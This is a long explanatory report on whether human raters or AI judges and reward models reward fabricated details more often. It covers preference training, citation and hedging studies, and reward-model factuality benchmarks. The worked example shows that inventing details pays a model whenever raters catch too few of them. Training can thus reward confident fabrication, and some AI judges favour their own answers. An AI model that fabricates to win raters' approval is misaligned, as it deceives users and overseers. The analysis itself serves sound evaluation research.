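# Do human raters or AI raters reward fabricated details more often?

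## What it means for a rater to reward a fabricated detail

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their behaviour from comparisons. A rater, either a person or another language model, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect these choices in bulk, train models to produce answers like the ones raters picked, and rank finished models by how often raters prefer their answers.

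A fabricated detail is something a language model invented and presented as fact, such as a name, a percentage, a quotation, an event or a journal article. When only one of two answers contains fabricated details, the rater's choice either rewards the fabrication or counts against it. A rater can reward a fabrication without approving of it, because the rater may not notice it.

Human raters include crowd workers, ordinary chatbot users and experts. AI raters include AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare or score answers, and reward models, which are models trained specifically to output scores.

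### From a choice to a training signal

A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict text in a huge collection of documents. Developers usually then train it on example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, describes how developers next use comparisons between answers to train the model.

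Preference data records which answer a rater judged better. Some rating screens offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and others offer an eight-point scale with no tie. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct. The rater only judged it better than the other answer, and both may be wrong. An answer with an invented reference can therefore be labeled "chosen" because the other answer was off-topic, and the label doesn't record that reason.

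The usual way to turn such bits into something a computer can optimise is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. A gap of zero means that A wins half the time, and a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing.

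A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a question and an answer. Developers train it by minimising −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. This raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also limits how far the chatbot can drift from its starting point.

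Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs and the same formula, but for r it substitutes

β × log(probability of the answer under the model in training ÷ its probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant that sets how strong the brake is. Training widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer on this measure. Either way the rater's choice enters the same equation, and a steady lean towards answers with invented details would enter with it.

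Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure but replaces the human rater with an AI judge. Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI, in which a model chose between two answers using written principles. RLAIF has since become a default method, according to Lambert, whose rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is the reverse. The distinction matters for fabrication because random disagreement tends to average out over many thousands of comparisons, while a consistent bias does not. But the rule is about preference data in general, and whether people have low bias about invented details in particular is an empirical question.

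A reward model is an AI rater even when people made every choice in its training data, so if it favours fabricated details, it may have learned that from people.

### Fabricated, false and unsupported claims

Researchers call most of this "hallucination", a word they use in several incompatible ways. A claim is false if it conflicts with the facts. It is unsupported if the document, web page or image given or cited as its source does not back it, even if the claim is true. A fabricated detail is one the model made up. It is nearly always false, though an invented number can be right by luck.

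*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of answers that have some of these properties but not others. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers "Tokyo, 2021", which is false because the Paris games have taken place since, but the model invented nothing. In another example, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where the document says they were held. The model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document. In a third, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections of novels. Only the description of the bookstore is a fabrication in the sense that matters for this question.

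Most of the difficulty in defining a fabricated detail comes from details that are true but missing from the source. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a machine-written summary that calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The added title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that researchers had reached no consensus on whether a summary may contain such additions, and supports allowing them if they are factual and improve the summary.

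*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally states the choice between two criteria for question answering, where the source is a short reference answer. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under a factual-correctness criterion, it fails only if some claim contradicts the reference or some specific claim is untrue. Both criteria pass a correct answer with no added detail, and both fail a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail. A correct answer with a true detail missing from the reference fails only the faithfulness criterion. A study that applies this criterion and reports the failures as "fabrication" will therefore count some raters as rewarding fabrication when they preferred true information.

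Some citations are hard to classify, but a citation to a paper that does not exist is plainly fabricated. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reproduces one from a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It cites an article on avatar-based interaction by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and gives a real journal's name, a volume, page numbers and a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication). That volume contains no such article, and the DOI was invented too. Anyone who looks up the citation can find this out in a minute or so.

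A real paper cited for a claim it does not contain is harder to catch. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate layer of miscitation and grades citations on six levels: the cited paper is unrelated to the claim; it addresses the topic but not the claim; the citing text misreports its values or interpretation; the paper states the opposite; it supports the claim only in part; or the citation is accurate. Its example comes from human authors, who widely cited a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, accordingly checks first whether a cited paper exists and then whether it supports the claim.

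A miscitation cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. The reference isn't fabricated, but if the model also made up the finding it credits to the paper, that finding is a fabricated detail. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, calls this fictional attribution, which means invented information about a real entity, such as a quotation nobody can confirm. Raters would probably catch fewer of these than wholly invented papers, because looking up the title isn't enough to expose them.

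### Detection, penalty and win rate

Studies of raters often fail to separate three quantities that can vary independently. The detection rate is the share of fabricated details that a rater notices. The penalty is how much a noticed fabrication lowers the answer's chance of winning. The net win rate is how often the answer with fabrications wins overall. Preference data records only the net win rate.

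The win rate also depends on why the rater rewards an invented detail. A surface cue is a visible feature, such as length, confidence or the number of citations, that can sway a rater without any checking. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen such influences on AI judges. Its example for citations is an answer that claims 0.11 is greater than 0.9 "according to" volume 4 of a *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. It also lists concreteness, a preference for answers with specific details such as numerical values. An invented reference or statistic is thus itself a surface cue, because it looks like knowledge.

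Zhou and colleagues distinguish judgment error, in which a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see that an answer is wrong, from judgment bias, in which features irrelevant to the task sway the judge. Judgment error is close to a low detection rate, and judgment bias is close to the credit for surface cues. Neither quite covers a rater who recognizes the fabrication but picks the answer anyway because it is otherwise more useful or better written. That rater applies a low penalty, which is hard to call a mistake if the instructions didn't say how much weight to give fabrications.

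### Why a capable fact-checker can still choose the fabrication

Finding errors in an answer is a different task from judging which answer is better. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) used a separate prompt for each of two tasks with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the first, GPT-4 had to count the factual inaccuracies in an answer, and the prompt included a warning that eloquent responses may still contain many. In the second, it had to estimate the probability that an extremely critical user would feel completely satisfied, with no instruction to look for errors. A model could do well on the first task and still give a fluent, partly invented answer a high mark on the second.

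Pairwise prompts mix the tasks. One common version, reproduced in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), tells the rater to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The factors are unweighted, and an invented detail can make an answer look better on depth and level of detail. A prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) puts following the user's instruction first, then lists accuracy and level of detail side by side.

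Other prompts do more to help judges detect errors. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) gives a prompt for Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, that requires the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, and correct any mistakes. The judge considers helpfulness, relevance and concision only after that. This should help with errors in things the judge knows. It helps much less with an obscure reference, because the judge's own answer comes from the same kind of memory as the candidates' answers and contains nothing to check the reference against. The prompt also doesn't specify how much a mistake should count against an answer.

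Instructions for human raters also leave room to reward fabricated details. The labelling guide in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranks truthfulness above helpfulness for most tasks and counts making up facts as a failure of truthfulness. It makes an exception when one output is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the subject is not high-stakes, so a rater can follow the guide and still prefer an output with a made-up fact. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, rated the unsupported information, and then gave an overall verdict on usefulness, "weighing everything up". This procedure made them check for unsupported claims but let them decide how heavily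 to penalize them.

A rater's score on a fact-checking test is roughly an upper limit on how often that rater will detect fabricated details when choosing between responses. A rater who is only choosing may not check the facts at all, and one who does check may still prefer the response with the fabrication for its other merits.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative; nobody measured them. Take two answers that are equally good except that one contains some invented details and the other is plainer. Each invented detail that the rater misses adds c to the first answer's score, because it makes the answer look better informed. Each one that the rater catches subtracts d. If the rater catches a share q of them, one invented detail contributes on average

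(1 − q) × c − q × d

which is positive whenever q is below c / (c + d). Below that threshold, fabrication pays.

Let c be 0.2 and d be 0.8, in log-odds. The threshold is then 0.2. Even with a penalty four times the size of the credit, the rater has to catch more than one invention in five before inventing stops paying. With three invented details and q at 0.1, the average gap is 3 × (0.18 − 0.08) = 0.3, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the fabricating answer about 57% of the wins. At q = 0.5 the gap is −0.9 and it wins about 29%. (Putting the average score into the formula is a shortcut. If the rater catches or misses each detail independently, averaging the win probabilities themselves gives 57% and 32%.)

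Even a modest win rate of 57% matters, because a reward model that fits many such choices will learn the gap of 0.3 and apply it to every new answer, including in training runs where no person reads the answers.

Now take a rater who notices and does not mind. This one catches 80% of the inventions but subtracts only 0.02 for each. The threshold rises to about 0.91, the rater falls short of it, and the fabricating answer wins about 52% of the time. A much less observant rater, who catches 30% and subtracts 0.8 each time, holds the same answer to 43%. Five imaginary raters, all with c = 0.2 and all facing three invented details, compare like this:

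| Detection rate (q) | Cost when caught (d) | Threshold for q | Average score gap | Fabricating answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | +0.30 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.90 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.91 | +0.07 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.91 | 29% |

Two of these raters produce the same 29% win rate, but one catches half the inventions and penalizes them heavily, while the other catches nearly all of them and penalizes them less than half as much. The win rate alone can't distinguish the two, yet they need different remedies. A rater who misses inventions needs sources or time, while one who notices them but penalizes them lightly needs different instructions. The credit c may also vary. A rater who strongly favors specifics, with c and d both at 0.8, has a threshold of 0.5.

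The result also depends on the competing answer. If it has three true details where the other has three invented ones, both get credit for looking informed, and the honest answer gains an advantage only if the rater can tell true details from invented ones. Suppose the rater wrongly flags a share f of the true details and deducts d for each. The honest answer's lead is then 3 × (q − f) × (c + d). General suspicion raises f along with q, so it does little to increase that lead. With c and d back at 0.2 and 0.8, if a rater catches half of the invented details but also flags 40% of the true ones, the honest answer leads by only 0.3, and the fabricating answer still wins 43% of the time.

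### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To compare how often people and AI raters reward fabrication, both should judge the same pairs of answers, because detection depends heavily on the material. A person may spot an invented local restaurant that an AI judge has no record of, while the judge may know that a theorem does not exist. Ideally, the two answers in a pair would differ only in the fabricated details, since the answer containing them may otherwise win because it is longer or better organised. Someone other than the raters being tested has to establish which details are invented. The answers should not come from the model that is judging, because language models tend to prefer their own responses, as Lambert notes. Both kinds of rater should also see the answers in varied order.

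Human and AI raters also need the same instructions. When Valjakka and colleagues changed the criterion in an AI judge's prompt from faithfulness to factual correctness, the judge labelled the same answers differently. If people answer "which is better?" while a model answers "which is more accurate?", the result mostly reflects the difference between the questions. The procedure for human evaluators in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, is worth using for both kinds of rater. The evaluators did not know which model had written an answer, consulted a reliable source where appropriate, and chose from 13 labels whose scores the researchers had fixed in advance.

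Both raters need the same access to sources, whether that is the document, a search engine, or neither. If a person has a browser and a model has only its memory, comparing them measures the effect of the browser.

Time is the hardest condition to equalise. A crowd worker may have a couple of minutes per pair, while the nearest equivalent for an AI judge is how much text it may generate and how many searches it may run before its verdict. There is no way to convert one into the other, so it is sensible to report the limits for both raters and, where money allows, vary them.

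## What human raters reward when they do not check

To catch an invented detail, a rater usually has to find a document that bears on the claim and read enough of it to tell whether the claim is true. An answer of a few paragraphs may contain a dozen such claims, and paid annotators have little time to check them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers 30 pence to score a pair of chatbot answers for overall quality and 60 pence to mark a pair for errors. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair for scoring and less than three minutes for marking errors. The people marking errors were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they also had to watch for at least six other kinds of error. By comparison, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*,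 allowed themselves up to 30 minutes per claim when they fact-checked a sample of chatbot conversations.

People who ask their own questions don't check much either. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT questions of their choice and rate how much they trusted the replies. Some replies had numbered citations, and moving the mouse over a number revealed a web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations, just under 10%. Counting this as checking is generous, since seeing an address is not the same as reading the page.

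More time doesn't help a rater who lacks the background. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 150 votes that scientists had cast on answers about research literature, and had to set 17 aside because they didn't know the subject well enough to judge. Raters also often have no source to open, because many rating screens show only a question and two answers, and a model that answers from memory has no source to provide.

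### Overall scores and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues studied what influences the single overall score a rater gives a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models of the time (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Cohere's Command) wrote most of them, and the rest were the human-written versions from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error. These included factual mistakes, refusals, repetition and inconsistency with the request, which for a summary means misreporting the article. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

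The researchers then used the first group's error marks to predict the second group's scores. Their method, lasso regression, sets the weight of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight, and the other four were too rare for the researchers to learn much about them. Refusing to answer lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it by much less.

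That low weight could mean that the scorers missed errors or that they noticed them but penalized them little, since one group gave the scores and another marked the errors. Some evidence suggests that the scorers missed mistakes. The error markers also gave an overall score after working through their checklist, and in almost every category their scores tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. Some of this difference is bound to come from consistency, since they were scoring texts they had just marked. But it also fits the idea that errors affect scores more when raters have been asked to look for them.

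As an attention check, the researchers also included answers that a model had written for a different request. The instructions told workers to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, so the mismatch should not have affected their accuracy ratings, but they marked these answers as factually wrong more often. Annoyance at an off-topic answer apparently affected their judgment of its facts. A good first impression can probably also lead raters to miss real errors.

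### Confident wording

The second experiment tested one source of good impressions, the style of an answer. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions. One told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to be cautious and uncertain, and two more to use simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 new answers, with Llama 2 13B Chat replacing the human-written texts. Because a style instruction might change how many errors a model makes, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group marked an error, excluding refusals.

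| Style instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers judged the assertive answers the most accurate of the three types and the cautious answers the least, while the researchers found the reverse for both kinds of error. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in assertive answers at about one-eleventh of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half of the researchers' rate for cautious answers.

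The researchers' rates are based on only about 60 answers per style (300 answers across five styles), so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they say their labels are not strictly unbiased. They combined several workers' marks by majority, which hides errors that only one worker spotted. If each of four workers notices an error a quarter of the time, at least three of them will notice it only about 5% of the time. So individual workers probably noticed more errors than the table shows. But the majority rule does not explain why the crowd marked fewer errors in the style where the researchers found the most.

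For the inconsistency columns, crowd workers had the source on the screen and could compare a summary with the article in the request. Without a style instruction, they still marked inconsistency in only a third as many answers as the researchers did. A missing source therefore can't be the only reason raters miss errors.

Answers that sounded more confident also scored higher. A third group of workers rated how assertive each answer sounded, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may simply sound more assured. The style instructions are better evidence, because the assertive one raised scores slightly and the cautious one produced the worst-rated answers. But cautious answers also tended to be shorter and state fewer facts, which may have lowered their scores independently of their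 tone.

These results come from 2023 models, and the errors include ordinary mistakes as well as fabrications. When the tone was assertive, people marked a smaller share of the errors and gave higher scores. The same could happen with fabricated details, since a model normally states them as confidently as everything else.

### Credit for citations

A citation should work differently from tone, because it gives the rater a source to check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond to citations, using a public website where anyone could ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. The study gathered about 12,000 votes on 13 models, nearly all of them with web search, over seven weeks in the spring of 2025.

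To find out which features winning answers tended to have, the researchers added the difference between the two answers on each feature to the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature won more often. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage on the researchers' normalised scale corresponds to about a 55% chance of winning. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to about 58%.

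The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims, using more than 20,000 pages cited in roughly 800 conversations, about 100 for each type of question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims with their links and labelled each linked page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

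Voters thus rewarded an unsupported claim with a link almost as much as a supported one. Among the irrelevant citations, the researchers found models inventing a connection between the page and the claim, citing pages that were only loosely related, or presenting inferences that departed subtly from the page. A voter who doesn't open the link can't tell these from citations that support the claim. The null result for contradicting citations may mean that voters ignored contradictions, or that there were too few to measure an effect.

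Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Systems that search more also cite more, so voters may have been rewarding better research that happened to come with more links, both relevant and irrelevant. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 64% of its contests when set to retrieve a lot of web material and 58% on the medium setting, and at the higher setting it wrote longer answers with more citations.

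Randomised experiments avoid this problem, though the two available ones measured trust instead of choices between answers. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer. People in the reference group saw valid links with some answers and broken or invented links with others, and both kinds produced the same increase. The text of each answer was the same either way, so this is about as direct as the evidence on fabricated references gets.

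Ding and colleagues showed participants citations to either relevant web pages or pages picked at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, but relevant ones raised it more. Perhaps the few people who looked at a random address could see at once that it had nothing to do with their question, which is harder with a plausible invented reference. People who looked also trusted the answer less, although the experiment doesn't show which caused the other. Five citations raised trust no more than one. This is hard to reconcile with the preference for more citations on Search Arena, and it is a reason to suspect that part of the 0.209 comes from length or thoroughness.

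### Why researchers voted differently

SciArena works much like Search Arena, but its voters are researchers who ask about scientific literature. The first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site has collected over 20,000 votes. Zhao and colleagues repeated the citation analysis on 3,000 votes, used OpenAI's o4-mini to label the citations, and got a different result.

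| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | anyone visiting the site | researchers |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | no significant effect | (included above) |
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Among researchers, the sheer number of citations hardly mattered, and bad citations cost an answer about as much as good ones earned it.

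Expertise is the natural explanation. Someone who works in a field may recognise a cited paper and know roughly what it found, so checking takes almost no effort. In Li and Aral's experiment, reference links raised trust more among people with less education, which is consistent with this explanation. But general education is a poor measure of how well someone knows a particular literature. The best test would be to give the same researchers questions outside their own fields, and nobody has done this.

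Citation count mattered far less on SciArena than on Search Arena, and the type of question doesn't seem to be the reason. On Search Arena, the effect of citation count was largest for questions that asked for analysis and not significant for practical guidance. SciArena's questions mostly ask for explanations of concepts, surveys of the state of the art and accounts of open challenges, which are much closer to analysis than to guidance, so question type alone would predict a larger effect there. The scientific subject matter could still play a part regardless of who is voting, perhaps because anyone reading about science pays more attention to what a citation says.

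The raters may also have differed in effort. The trained researchers had agreed to a task and learned how to do it, while a visitor to Search Arena could vote on a whim. The smaller effect of length on SciArena fits with more careful reading, and so does the stability of its votes. Annotators who re-evaluated their own examples at least two weeks later agreed with themselves 94% of the time, and a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time. On Search Arena, experts agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time in a sample of 100, leaving out ties. That gap is partly due to how personal many Search Arena questions are, and we can't tell from a vote whether anybody opened a link.

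Some of the difference may have nothing to do with the voters. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages from the literature, so an extra citation doesn't indicate a better search, though it might on Search Arena. It also strips out formatting such as bold type and bullet points, which could distract voters. SciArena counts irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the negative coefficient could come mainly from contradictions, which would bother an expert much more than a loosely related paper. An answer that misuses its papers is probably weaker in other ways too, and voters may have been reacting to those weaknesses.

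Expertise and effort together seem the most likely explanation for most of the gap, but SciArena's voters had both, so their effects can't be separated. Search Arena is probably the better guide to preference data from ordinary users, and SciArena to the data a developer could get by paying specialists in the right field.

### What people ask for and what they choose

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale provide some evidence that people do care whether details are invented. They analysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Many respondents mentioned fabrication directly, including one who wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up".

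The same dataset contains conversations in which participants chose between chatbots' answers. The researchers fact-checked 50 of these conversations, picked at random. Most made no significant factual claims and covered topics like recipes, travel suggestions or morals. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, nine had at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

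Two cases are too few to establish a rate or to show whether people pick the less accurate option more often than chance. They are still useful examples because readers would easily miss the errors, which were slightly wrong figures or invented book titles credited to real authors. Two of the mistakes concerned health, including an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the United States. A person who asked for the truth and then picked such an answer most likely didn't notice the error.

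Users' knowledge mattered here too. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and mistook the accurate replies for propaganda. So human raters sometimes penalise true details too.

### Hedged answers

A model that doesn't know something can invent an answer or say that it isn't sure, so how raters judge admissions of uncertainty affects how much a model gains by inventing. PRISM respondents often asked for models to admit uncertainty, but older preference data slightly favors answers that don't.

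Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Raters also preferred plain texts to those that expressed certainty, by 9%, although the researchers had expected them to favour extra certainty. Raters favoured statements with no comment on how sure the model was, which is how fabricated details usually appear.

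The effect is small, and one of the four datasets is labelled synthetic, so some of these choices may not be human. The comparison also doesn't account for whether the answers were correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A rater who knows nothing else therefore has some reason to prefer the unhedged answer, but a weak one, because 75.3% of all the wrong answers carried no hedge. When both answers are wrong, this preference favours the model that stated its guess as fact over the one that admitted to guessing.

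In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants hard trivia questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on answers with openings like "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings like "The answer is" just as often. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So people take the model to be confident unless the answer is hedged.

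Participants in a later version of the game learned after each round whether the chatbot had been right. When its wording matched its accuracy, they came to rely on confident answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1% of the time. But when the chatbot made a few confident mistakes early on, they relied on its wrong but confident answers 73% of the time, and their scores had not fully recovered by the end. People who rate answers for preference data don't normally get this feedback, so they are unlikely to learn that they rewarded a confident fabrication.

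Newer work mostly supports the finding that people dislike visible uncertainty. Li and Aral found that colouring parts of an answer according to the model's confidence made people less willing to trust and share the answer, whether the confidence shown was high or low. Reward models show a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all those tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one.

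The exception is *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people worked with an AI system and decided whether to accept what it told them. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the system was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change. So people can make good use of well-placed hedges. But when the system placed hedges by its own measure of uncertainty, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns, and people became no better at telling correct turns from wrong ones.

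## What AI raters reward when they see only the text

AI raters, like most people who vote on chatbot answers, usually see only a question and two answers. They don't get bored or run short of time, but without a source or a search engine they can only check a claim against what they retained from training.

AI judges and reward models draw on that memory differently. A judge reads instructions and can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. A reward model normally does neither, so its preference data largely determines how much it rewards accuracy.

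### Recognising a fabrication from memory

Some invented details conflict with what a model has learned. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI raters pick the best answer, includes a question about the differences between Test and one-day cricket. According to one of the wrong answers, both teams in a Test match play at least four innings each. If a model was trained on text about cricket, the correct limit of two will have appeared in that text many times.

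Another wrong answer describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. A model's training data probably contains nothing that denies this bonus exists, but people have written so much about the rules of cricket that the data would almost certainly mention the bonus if it were real.

Memory helps much less with obscure details. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that cites page 143 of an invented book, *Advanced Algorithms for Computational Mathematics: The Art Of Decimal-Comparison*, by R. Patel. If an AI judge doesn't recognize the book, that is little evidence that it is fake, because the judge won't recognize most real textbooks either.

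A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge would recognise a share k of the real items of some kind, and would never recognise an invented one. When it fails to recognise an item, the odds that the item is invented rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − k)

Suppose an item is equally likely to be real or invented, and let k be the chance that the judge would recognise it if it were real. If k is 0.95, as it might be for the rules of a major sport, the judge's failure to recognise the item raises the probability that it is invented from 50% to 95%. If k is 0.1, as it might be for ordinary textbooks, the probability rises only to 53%. (Both values of k are illustrative.) A judge that penalised every textbook reference it didn't recognise would therefore penalise honest answers almost as often as dishonest ones.

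This account is an inference from how language models work, and the evidence for it is indirect. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on the same preference data and had them pick the one accurate answer out of four. The Llama 3.1 version with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 74.3% of the time, and the version with 70 billion did so 81.3% of the time. The gap fits the account because larger models retain more facts, but they also reason better, which could explain it too.

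### When the judge and the writer share the same errors

A common worry is that an AI rater may have learned the same falsehoods as the model that wrote the answer, because both were trained on much the same text. If a misconception is widespread online, the rater could accept an answer that repeats it and mark down one that corrects it.

This is more of a problem for misconceptions than for fabricated details. A model that lacks a fact fills the gap with something plausible, and it will often produce a different name or number on a second try, so a judge is unlikely to already hold the same false belief. More likely, the judge doesn't know the fact either and accepts the detail because it seems plausible, for the same reasons that the writer produced it.

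A finding from Malik and colleagues fits this argument but doesn't prove it. They collected some wrong answers by letting models make their own mistakes and others by telling models to insert subtle errors. Reward models had more trouble with the models' own mistakes. Perhaps other models also tend to accept those errors as correct, or perhaps the inserted ones were just cruder.

The researchers also had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. AI judges can show a similar preference. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2 scored its own answers an average of 7.64, while other judges scored them 6.58. ChatGPT, however, scored its own answers lower than other judges did, at 5.21 against 5.72. These preferences could come from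 wording and layout as much as from shared beliefs.

### Picking the accurate answer out of four

The factuality part of RewardBench 2 tests directly for factual errors, not for a cue that accompanies them, though it mixes fabricated details with ordinary mistakes. It has 475 questions from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the answers as accurate or inaccurate. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was the most accurate, and dropped the questions on which the two models disagreed, around 30% of the total.

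These are some of the factuality scores from June 2025. The highest among the leading raters was 87.2%.

| Rater | Type | Picked the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | AI judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AI judge | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AI judge | 67.4% |

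Researchers still use the test, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). But all the raters in the table are at least a year and a half old, and the much stronger models released since then probably do better.

Claude Opus 4 failed on 17.3% of the sets of four, which means it ranked one to three inaccurate answers above the accurate one. If it ranked answers the same way in pairs, with only one inaccurate answer in each, it would prefer the inaccurate answer 6% to 17% of the time. So a strong judge in mid-2025 rejected most factual errors on the kinds of questions that ordinary users ask, without looking anything up.

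The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is odd, because Malik and colleagues kept only questions for which this model had already picked the accurate answer when asked which was the most accurate. In the test itself, judges either chose the best answer or rated each one from 1 to 10, and they reported whichever method worked better for each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then agreed with its earlier choice only 73.3% of the time. Some of this gap must be chance, since the model may have picked the right answer to a close question by luck the first time. But a gap would also be expected if a judge gives facts less weight when asked about overall quality.

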